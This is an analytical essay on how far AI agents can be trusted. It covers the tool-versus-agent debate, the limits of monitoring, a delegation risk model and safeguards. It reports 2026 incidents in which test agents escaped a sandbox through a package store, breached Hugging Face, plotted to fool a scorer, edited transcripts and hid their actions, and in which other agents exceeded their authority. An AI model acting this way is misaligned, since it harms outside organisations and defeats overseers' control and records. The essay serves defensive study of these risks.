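OpenAI uses software tools to monitor everything Astra does, both inside the company and for customers. This monitoring covers far more cases than any test could, including situations nobody would have thought to simulate. However, the tools can count only the misbehaviour they recognise, so an agent that can sometimes evade them will misbehave more often than its record shows.

RBC-Ukraine reports OpenAI's view that fixed tests, observation in use and adversarial audits are more convincing together than any one alone. This is reasonable because their weaknesses differ. Fixed tests allow fair comparisons between models but are easy to recognise. Audits find rare failures but don't show how common they are. Observation shows what happens in practice but can't safely cover situations where one failure would be a disaster. An agent that could recognise all three could still pass, but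 it would have to avoid mistakes in many more places.

### People are trusted on their records

Employers can't read minds, but they hire accountants, pilots and surgeons based on qualifications, references and past work, and this usually goes well. It may seem unfair to demand more of an AI agent, especially when inspection works so poorly. In AuditBench, for example, the best way of finding hidden behaviour was a behavioural test.

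The comparison shows that trust doesn't require certainty about motives, but an employer who reads a reference also knows a great deal about people in general. Most applicants grew up among others, fear prison and disgrace, and find it tiring to keep up a pretence for years. A candidate with a good record and a hidden plan would have had to keep up the pretence with colleagues, friends and family, in thousands of situations that nobody designed as a test. This knowledge makes a clean record more convincing because it makes pretence a less likely explanation for it. In the Bayesian example, it amounts to starting well below 10% and assuming that the candidate recognises few of the tests.

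Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI agents. Their records may also go out of date when a developer replaces the model with a new version. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 responded quite differently to the same line in a prompt, so a principal who had learned how the earlier model behaved would have been wrong about the later one.

In other respects AI agents are easier to judge than people. Apollo could put Astra in the same situation 10,000 times. Thousands of customers may also use the same model, and their combined experience could form a longer record than any person has. But the copies are not independent. If one of a firm's 1,000 copies has a hidden goal, all of them may have it, whereas a firm that hires 1,000 accountants on good references may get only a few thieves.

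## Would building AI as a tool avoid the problem?

An agent's good record is hard to interpret because the agent may have a reason to look trustworthy. A system with no goals of its own would have no such reason, so people could test it until it worked and then rely on it. In 2012, Karnofsky thought even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, could be such a system.

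*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes the main attraction of building AI as a tool. If an AGI only calculated and displayed its results, people could examine its reasoning and predictions without fear that it was deliberately misleading them. Some experiments would also be safer. Someone who wanted to build an agent with a certain goal could first ask the tool for the best plan to achieve it, then change the goal if the plan was alarming.

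Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard in conversation. One was that a tool would have to go out and collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and list what else would help, and that people could stop reviewing these requests step by step once they knew the process worked. Another was that only an agent could improve itself. He thought a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. Some people expected programmers to build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky thought such programmers would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

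### What "report the answer" involves

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that showing people a plan is harder to program than it sounds in English. Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a short loop of code that scored every possible action, kept the best one and ended with a command called "report". Yudkowsky listed four things the program had to do that nobody had explained how to code: understand what the user wanted, predict the results of actions, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the outcome to the user.

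A chess move is harder to explain than a route, which a map can show. If IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of this, so the program needs a rule for what to include. One precise rule would be to predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation and select the explanation that brings those beliefs closest to the truth. But a program that follows this rule chooses its output for its effect on a person, which a tool in the sense used here does not do.

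Small mistakes in defining the intended effect could also be serious. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader who wrote as Viliam_Bur, a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no cure and that the user will certainly die soon. The user despairs and commits suicide. A program that scored its answers only on cost and accuracy might rank this one first, because it got rid of the disease at no cost and its prediction came true.

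Scoring something else brings other problems. If the program scores how good the final outcome is, it may tell the user something false that leads to that outcome. If it scores how happy the user is, it may recommend drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" is not yet a specification, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

The disagreement becomes clearer if we write down two rules that a program might follow. Let P be whatever the user wants to maximise, A an action and R a report:

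- A* = arg max over A of E[P | someone carries out A], followed by a description of A*
- R* = arg max over R of E[P | the user reads R]

Suppose surgery cures 90% of patients with some condition, and tablets cure 60%. Half of the patients who read an honest account of the surgery are too frightened to have any treatment. With invented numbers, the program's options are:

| Report | Patients who follow it | Cured if they follow it | Cured overall |
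|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account of the surgery | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Honest account of the tablets | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| False claim that the surgery is painless | 100% | 90% | 90% |

A program that searches for the best action recommends surgery and describes it honestly. If the program instead searches for the report that will lead to the most cures, it writes a deceptive one, because deceiving patients cures more of them. This happens without any hostility toward the patients or any attempt by the program to protect itself.

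Karnofsky meant the search for the best action. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relies on the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that a system can optimise its advice for good results without optimising it to win acceptance, but adds that competition may still favour AI systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

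In the discussion below Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky suggested that the program could print a description of its plan, A*, by a fixed procedure that ignored how the user would react. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for a plan from a mind very unlike ours. Suppose one of two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music collection. A useful description would mention the music, but a program can't list every consequence of a plan, so it needs a way to pick out the ones people care about.

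Karnofsky answered that software developers deal with such problems all the time. Nobody could follow a printout of Google Maps's calculations, but its route map makes the result clear. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the program that won the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why.

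Yudkowsky was right that a good explanation depends on knowing the reader. But a program can use that knowledge without preferring that the reader act in a particular way. Similarly, a guidebook's author may mention steep stairs because some visitors will want to know about them, without minding whether anyone climbs them. The danger comes when a program selects explanations according to how readers react.

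Developers have trained many language models in roughly this way. People rate the model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the judges' preferences. They give sycophancy as a current example of what can go wrong, such as a model telling a vulnerable user that a dangerous belief is correct. A chatbot that only answers questions may therefore still not be a tool.

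### Answers that the user can't check

In Yudkowsky's other main example, the program reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and the user asks why. People can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the claimed shape. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but they are AI systems too, and a protein's shape doesn't show that it cures anything.

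The user could still have a laboratory make the protein and test it, as drug companies do with compounds that people have designed. If the program has no motive to mislead, its mistakes are ordinary errors, and trials should find many of them. But the user loses the view of the program's reasoning that Karnofsky had promised. Designers could require the program to propose only plans that people can understand, but then it would have to predict what people will understand, and the designers would again be specifying an effect on the user.

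Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A reader of a later post in the debate proposed a system that receives only a set of axioms and a mathematical statement, and returns a proof or a disproof. Its operators would reset it after each problem, so it would never learn about the outside world. A simple program could check the proof regardless of the system's goals. Another reader replied that such a system would be limited to abstract mathematics. It could solve engineering problems if its operators gave it some physics, but it would become more dangerous as they told it about the Earth and its people.

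Several readers complained that Yudkowsky had discussed only a few of the systems that Karnofsky meant. Karnofsky had pointed to a vast range of possible tools, while Yudkowsky had in mind one that did original research and wrote its own code. Google Maps is an existing tool that does neither. Someone replied by asking how anybody knew that the dangerous part of the range was small. If every tool powerful enough to be interesting turned out to be an agent, that would undermine the whole approach. Others saw plenty of room between Google Maps and the tool Yudkowsky had in mind. For example, programs that prove theorems had found results that no person had found.

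The complaint is fair, since Yudkowsky's argument is no reason to distrust a route planner. But a principal considering replacing an autonomous agent with a tool probably wants it to plan a business or design software, which is closer to what the tools Yudkowsky described would do.

### Plans that turn the tool into an agent

Even a tool that describes its plans honestly might produce a plan that makes it an agent. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, considers a user who wants the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most intelligent one. A plan in which the tool runs the project will often beat one in which people follow a list of steps, since the tool can react to whatever happens. The highest-scoring plan may therefore be to give the tool the goal and let it act.

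The plan doesn't have to be that explicit. It might have the user copy the software into another program, or consult the tool every morning and do as it recommends. Despite the title of Armstrong's post, the tool doesn't have to want anything, because a search for effective plans is enough to find this one.

One reader suggested telling the tool to do a certain task and then stop. Armstrong replied that this would stop the calculation, but that the plan it left behind could still turn the tool into an agent. Another reader objected to reasoning about vague hypothetical machines, arguing that future tools would probably grow out of earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, and that Google Maps gives people directions to the place they ask for. Armstrong said that he could build a simple example in which his conclusion certainly held, but that finding out how far it applied to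 real systems would take much longer.

Armstrong's earlier post *Tools versus agents* considers what a human decision-maker adds. An agent could carry out a plan to kill the whole population one person at a time, but a tool would achieve nothing by proposing it, because people would refuse or stop after the first few deaths. For the same reason, though, a tool would favour plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent tool was only slightly safer than an agent.

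That conclusion depends on which rule the tool follows. A tool that predicts how people will respond to its plans has a reason to make them attractive. If the tool instead scores each plan as though somebody will carry it out in full, it may list the mass murder openly, where the user can see that something is wrong.

The plan to give the tool control would also appear on such a list, and the user could reject it. Whether users would reject it depends partly on economics.

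### Would agents win anyway?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they mostly wouldn't. People don't want good advice about a route, he writes, but to be at their destination without driving. A person who approves each step also slows everything down. If a person takes up a share h of the time a process needs, and the machine doing the rest becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

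Human review limits how much a faster machine can speed up a decision, which is an example of Amdahl's law. Gwern gives the example of a firm that trades shares by computer. If human review takes up half the time needed to make a decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the firm's speed. As the machine gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time. If a job takes ten hours of computing and one hour of review, making the computing 100 times faster cuts it to six minutes, and review then takes up 91% of the total.

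The person using the tool may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, and later they picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, even trivial ones like clicking on the wrong square. He also expects people to check a tool's answers less carefully the more they use it, so in practice users may make very few of the decisions that are formally theirs.

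Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. If it receives measurements at random temperatures, it needs about 1,000 to find the answer to within a degree or so. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range every time, and ten measurements are enough. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became better than any person only after it played against itself and tried positions that never occurred in the human games.

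Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and he accepts that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

The argument about learning is weaker than it may seem, because a program can choose its own examples during training without having any authority once training is over. AlphaGo practised on a simulated board, where a bad move did no harm, and the finished network could just as well have shown its suggestions to a human player. Drexler also treats learning and competence as separable. The economic argument is harder to answer, because the review that makes a tool safer also causes the delay.

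### Services instead of agents

In his report, Drexler expects tools to do well despite these pressures. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", each service performs a bounded task, and one such task is developing new services. Together, the services could eventually do everything people want from a general AI, without any single system that pursues its own goals across all areas of life. Agents would be one kind of product among others. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* sums up his question as what would happen if future AI looked a lot like current AI, only better. Its example is Google Translate, which could become better than any human translator and still do nothing but translate.

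Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, which is a good reply to the point about speed. A trading firm that makes thousands of decisions a second can't review each one, but a company that sets its budget once a year loses almost nothing by spending a week on it. He also thinks AI could speed up AI research without reducing safety, because people can guide and monitor the work without taking part in every step.

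He doesn't claim that services are safe in general, since they could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services need further study. If one service suggests tasks, another carries them out and a third judges the results, the combination may pursue a goal that none of the parts has.

### How the 2012 predictions turned out

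Karnofsky was among the first to revise his view. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) put the risks of advanced AI first among the three. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, seemed to make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had recognised both possibilities but thought them unlikely. He still thought tools might work, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

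A few years later, it seemed his original prediction might come true after all. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was far more general than Google Maps, but it still answered questions and left the user to act. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked readers of an effective altruism forum to judge the old debate. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new systems were much more general than the tool camp had expected and much less like agents than the agent camp had expected. Oliver Habryka objected that a model trained to predict people would take on some of their agency.

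Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete, couldn't take long series of actions without people and couldn't learn as they went along, provided nobody had coordinated to prevent it. The condition about long series of actions failed after about three years. In 2026, Saul made over a thousand calls to other software in a day.

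On LessWrong, where the same question appeared, one reader credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate. The reader said people were rushing to turn the models into agents because there was so much money in it. The products now on sale support this. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents for 2025, and OpenAI's employees have given its coding agent tens of thousands of tasks. These figures show that agents have moved well beyond demonstrations, but not that they have replaced tools, since people still use the same models to answer questions, and many agents still ask for approval before important steps.

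In 2011, Tallinn warned that a trivial "master" program could turn a predictor into an agent. This may have been the most accurate forecast, since the scaffold around a language model does almost exactly that. Karnofsky had thought that connecting such a program to a predictor would be neither easy nor tempting, but people building on language models have found it both easy and tempting.

Some of the fears on the other side seem less plausible now too. People who worried about AGI used to tell a story about an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make as sure as possible that the cauldron is full. Another LessWrong reader expected that a robot running on a language model would simply fill the cauldron, and would stop if asked, but still thought that deception and the pursuit of power were valid concerns. A current model is also unlikely to suggest the cheapest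 "cure", because it has learned from vast amounts of text what people mean by a cure. But a model that understands what its user means may still do something else. When a user asked Astra only to investigate duplicate notifications, it read the company's Slack messages.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build something closer to Karnofsky's original idea. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without acting in it. LawZero, the research organisation he founded, developed the proposal further in 2026. Bengio and colleagues blame the dangers of current models on "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not show in what the model says. They think models learn this behaviour by imitating people, who have goals,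 and that training on human ratings makes it worse.

The design centres on a network called the Predictor. It receives a statement in ordinary language that is either true or false, such as "this change will delete the customer records", and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior P(S | D), the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to a statement S given the data D. Training corrects inconsistent probabilities. For example, a model that gave a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain would have to change at least one of these figures.

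The developers never use the effects of the Predictor's answers to adjust it, which Bengio and colleagues call "consequence-invariant" training. Suppose a gloomy forecast leads a company to cancel a project. In ordinary training on user feedback, the company's reaction could make gloomy forecasts more or less common in the future. Consequence-invariant training ignores that reaction, so it gives the Predictor no incentive to influence whether the project goes ahead. The Predictor can still forecast how people will respond to its answers, and can model how a liar would plan a fraud. Bengio and colleagues regard these as predictions about the world, as long as nothing selects an answer for its effects. The Predictor follows neither of the two rules above, because it doesn't search for the best action or the best report.

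When a task requires action, the design puts the agency into scaffolding code that people can read and audit, and the Predictor checks what that code may do. This check resembles the judge program that Melo and colleagues proposed. Their main difficulty was defining which outputs are acceptable. The Predictor would take the question in plain English, so nobody would have to write a formal definition, but the check would then depend on how good its estimates are and on the threshold. Small risks would also add up over an agent's many actions, so limiting the risk of each action would not be enough.

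Bengio and colleagues offer two semi-formal arguments for the design, one about the accuracy of its predictions and one about the safety of using them. Both depend on the Predictor being honest, meaning that its answers come close to the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a Predictor trained this way is highly unlikely to develop preferences. This is a claim about what the training rewards, and researchers have not yet tested it with the kind of evidence they have collected on ordinary language models. The Predictor would still be a neural network that only approximates its target, and its errors might not be random. Inspectors would need the same imperfect methods they use on other models to find out whether it had picked up a goal from the human text it was trained on.

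Forecasts can also change the events they predict. Imagine a bank that has a 95% chance of failing if the published forecast is above 50%, because depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and a 2% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 95% and 2% would both be accurate. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which one a Predictor should give, and a disinterested Predictor has no reason to prefer either, but its choice may decide whether the bank survives.

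Someone could also build an agent around the Predictor, even though the Predictor itself has no goal. A program could use the Predictor to find which of a thousand plans is most likely to make a million dollars, carry out that plan and repeat. The Predictor's answers would be honest, but the agent as a whole would have a goal. Auditors could at least read that goal in the scaffolding code, which they can't do when it is somewhere in the weights. But the code wouldn't show how the agent will pursue the goal, so its safety would depend on the questions its builders thought to ask before each action.

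Gwern's arguments apply here too. A developer who rules out learning from the results of deployment gives up valuable information about which answers work. Competitors who do learn from deployment may end up with more capable systems, though perhaps less honest ones. Bengio and colleagues think the Predictor could also serve as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. A company could use it this way without giving up its agents.

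### Making tools the easier choice

If the market favours agents, governments could change the incentives. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, has argued for policies that favour tools. He starts from the premise that developers can neither reliably predict what AI systems will do nor interpret their weights.

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and quite capable, but it only drives. AlphaFold is better than people at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it has no autonomy and does nothing else. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and capable, but its user takes any actions. He thinks people can keep control of systems that lack at least one of these properties, and he wants to stop anyone from developing systems that are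 highly autonomous, highly general and more capable than people.

His proposals include limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model, and strict liability for the most dangerous combination, which means that a company would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Narrower or less autonomous systems would face lighter rules. This would address the economic argument directly, because a company that removed human review to save time would take on a larger legal risk in exchange. (Other people would ban fully autonomous agents outright, which the next section considers.)

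Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to regulate, because people can add it after the developer has finished. A company may sell a model that only answers questions, and a customer with modest programming skills can turn it into an agent. Limits on computing power wouldn't stop people from doing this with existing models. Liability works better, since it can fall on whoever turned the tool into an agent, provided a court can identify them and they can afford to pay.

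## How much authority can be given to an agent that nobody can inspect?

A principal can give an agent work without being certain of its goals, just as an employer can hire a bookkeeper without being certain that the bookkeeper is honest. But the principal needs some idea of how much the work is worth and how much harm the agent could do them.

Suppose a job is worth $200 to the principal, such as checking a month of invoices. Let q be the chance that the agent does something harmful and unauthorised along the way, and L the loss if it does. Assuming that the agent finishes the job either way, the principal's average gain from delegating, in dollars, is

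200 − q × L

This is zero when L = 200/q, so that is the loss at which delegating breaks even.

| Chance of a harmful act (q) | Break-even loss (200/q) | Clean trials needed to show that q is this low (3/q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | $200,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | $2 million | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | $20 million | 300,000 |

The last column uses the 3/n rule for clean records, which assumes the agent behaves the same way in trials as in real work. Even if it does, an agent that could lose its principal $20 million would have to pass 300,000 trials before a $200 job was worth the risk.

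Lowering L is usually much easier. If software outside the agent caps the loss at $5,000, delegating pays as long as q is below 4%, and 75 clean trials are enough to show that. If the cap is $200, the principal can't lose on average, whatever q is. The principal then needs to know only whether the cap works, not what the agent is trying to do. Engineers can check the cap because it is ordinary software that they can read and test.

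An agent can cause losses larger than its spending cap, however. One with a budget of $100 can still offend a customer who brings in $50,000 a year. The cap also has to cover all of the agent's jobs together, because small losses add up. And one loss of $20 million has the same effect on an average as 100,000 losses of $200, although only the single large loss would close a small firm overnight.

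### When the chance depends on the stakes

So far q has been a fixed number. This is roughly right for a tool such as a route planner, which doesn't make more mistakes when its user is carrying something valuable. But an agent with its own goal may misuse its authority only when it has enough to gain, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Suppose an agent has done 3,000 jobs without a fault, each with authority over $100. The 3/n rule puts q below 0.1%. The principal considers giving it control of a $150,000 account. If q were 0.1%, the average loss would be $150 per job. Each job is worth $200, so giving the agent control of the account seems worthwhile.

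Now suppose there was a 5% chance from the start that the agent would take the money if it ever controlled more than $100,000. An agent like that would have done all 3,000 small jobs perfectly, so the record doesn't change the 5% chance. The average loss from the promotion is then $7,500 instead of $150.

The principal could raise the limit gradually, for example by doubling it after every hundred clean jobs. If the limit starts at $100 and the agent takes the money as soon as it controls more than $10,000, the principal loses $12,800, the first limit above that threshold, instead of $150,000. But an agent that expects further increases has a reason to wait for them. The principal could therefore lose the full final limit, so it has to be an amount the principal can afford to lose, however good the agent's record is.

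*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for delegating work to AI agents that relies partly on reputation. Under "graduated authority", agents with little reputation face caps on transactions and mandatory oversight, while those with a good reputation work with very little intervention. An agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so the paper suggests, among other remedies, replacing a single score with credentials for particular kinds of work, such as translating legal documents.

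Such a credential is better evidence of skill than a general score, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves when a lot is at stake unless the issuer has observed it in such a situation. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models adopted one. If they are right, the 5% in the example is too high for most agents, and graduated authority will usually work. In several incidents in 2026, agents used authority that nobody had given them.

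### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, where it had to exploit a flaw in a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents could install software packages from an internal store, but OpenAI did not allow them to use the internet or contact each other. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the most the models could do.

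METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to leave each other messages in the package store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people. OpenAI had invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to investigate together with a researcher from Redwood Research.

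The agents got onto the internet, found exposed login credentials, and took control of some of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release led the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind Saul, also took part.

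Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company had detected and analysed largely with AI of its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security alerts led it to the agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the breach.

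OpenAI could have found out earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team repaired the package store and the tests resumed, but the leaders directing the response did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

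### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first reported, on 21 July, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded that they had done it mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

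OpenAI had never built that check into its version of the test. The agents could have submitted their flags at any time, and the attack did nothing for their scores. This makes q harder to predict from what an agent stands to gain, because an agent acts on what it believes it can gain, and that belief can be mistaken, as it was here.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and took greater risks the longer they worked. A principal may therefore be able to lower q easily by limiting how long an agent can work on a problem and accepting reports of failure.

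The agents knew that they were exceeding their authority. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, and METR found that others that joined in recognised this too. They also tried to conceal what they had done. Badly designed tasks helped to cause this strategic behaviour towards an overseer, but bad programming alone doesn't explain it. METR's account gives no sign, however, that the agents were waiting for more power. They were trying to get a passing score, which makes them more like Cotra's sycophants than her schemers.

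METR's conclusion about motive rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out real causes. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", because there was so much of it. But the order of events supports the conclusion, since agents that wanted only the flags would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face days after they could produce the flags.

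The breach also shows a weakness in capping each agent's authority separately. Hundreds of agents, each allowed to do very little, divided up the work and shared what they found. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A cap has to cover everything that agents could do together if they can communicate, including agents whose principals think they are working alone.

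### Other cases in 2026

On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic was partly to blame because it had misconfigured the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had defeated restrictions that OpenAI thought were in place, but this difference mattered little to the organisations involved.

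In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 such incidents involving the leading companies' agents. Some agents did things their users didn't want, and others escaped from a test or made up their results. A principal can't work out q from these incidents, because nobody has counted how many jobs agents did without one. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so an agent in a public product may behave better. But the cases show that agents sometimes use authority they know they don't have.

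### Permissions that hold

The most direct way to limit an agent's authority is to give it access only to what its job requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, easily reversible work, but grant access to sensitive systems only for the length of the task. An agent that passes part of its job to another agent should pass on only the permissions for that part. For example, an agent that asks another to translate an invoice doesn't need to share the password to the accounts.

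Limits on an agent's permissions protect against both errors and deliberate misbehavior, because they don't depend on why the agent acts. If a bank refuses every payment above $500, it blocks mistaken and dishonest ones alike. This makes such limits more useful than a good track record when nobody can inspect the agent.

However, OpenAI's agents were under limits of this kind, and they escaped through the package store, which had its own connection to the internet. A limit protects against a strategic agent only if the agent can't find a way around it, and these agents were good at finding previously unknown flaws. Leaving a capability out is safer than filtering it. For example, a computer with no network connection is harder to escape from than one whose connection blocks most websites. A principal can also have an agent choose from a short list of approved suppliers instead of typing in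 an account number, much as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can reliably admit programs from a simple enough list.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face breach calls for familiar remedies, including least privilege, short-lived credentials, and close monitoring of machine accounts. It says the attacker used known techniques, though with new speed and autonomy. This is encouraging because companies already know how to apply these remedies. But a company that puts off repairs for a few weeks has less time than it used to for fixing a flaw if its own agents are looking for it.

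### Actions that people can undo

Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer or deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting the email or flagging a database entry. When an agent fails at something reversible, another agent can try again. If it fails at something critical and irreversible, they would have the system stop immediately or call in a person.

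Being able to undo an agent's actions protects well against mistakes, because people normally notice and correct them. It protects less well against deliberate harm that the agent conceals. If a firm keeps daily backups for 30 days, an agent could corrupt the firm's records and hide the changes for 31 days, by which time no clean backup would remain. Some harms, such as sending a trade secret to a competitor, can't be undone at all.

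The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, and at PocketOS they were not. If the company had kept a copy that the agent had no permission to touch, losing its data would have been only an inconvenience, whether or not the agent deleted it by mistake.

### Approval and records

A principal can also require a person's approval before the agent does anything important. This catches many errors, but it takes time. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 1,129 calls that Saul made in a day would take more than nine hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests eventually approve them by habit. They suggest letting low-risk steps through and demanding more of the reviewer when a decision is critical or the agent is uncertain. They also warn against adding a person mainly to have somebody to blame.

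Reviewers who do pay attention may still not understand what they are approving. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) calls an approval a rubber stamp if nobody could retrieve the reasons behind the decision. Explanations from the AI don't necessarily help. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

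Lumbroso proposes that an agent state what would have changed each important choice. In his example, an agent has to combine two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. The reviewer learns very little from that alone. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, the reviewer can check whether this is true. Lumbroso accepts that the agent could invent a reason, but checking may show that the reason is false. His examples come mostly from his own projects, and he offers them as illustrations rather than evidence that the method works better.

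Approval protects less well against an agent that behaves strategically, because the reviewer often sees only what the agent has chosen to present. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can't review everything a coding agent produces, so they should examine selected evidence that the work is sound. In this account, an agent's trustworthiness depends partly on "what it chooses to reveal". This works if the agent is honest, but a dishonest agent would reveal whatever was most reassuring, so it would be safer for the reviewer to pick some of the evidence at random.

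The approval must also come from someone authorised to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent stopped because it recognised that running code on the company's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A payment system should therefore accept an approval only from the principal, through a channel that agents can't write to.

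*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains why a principal needs different evidence to remove the approval step after a run of good work. Suppose an agent writes a small correction to a program. If a developer reads it before accepting it, the main question is whether the correction is right, and the developer will probably notice if it isn't. If the agent can install the same correction without review, the severity of a possible failure matters much more, because nobody may notice the mistake until the program breaks in use. The agent also built its good record while somebody was checking its work.

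Records of what an agent did let people find the cause of harm and stop it from happening again, though they can't prevent it the first time. METR could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they put a lot of work into finding ways to edit or delete them. They made some commands appear as different ones in about 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed, though only on a small scale.

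Records therefore protect against error in most cases, but they protect against an agent that acts strategically only if it can't change them. The simplest way to ensure this is to have a separate system record each action as it happens, in a file the agent can't access. Someone also has to read the records in time. No one found the attack through OpenAI's records until a week after it had peaked.

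### Who pays for the damage

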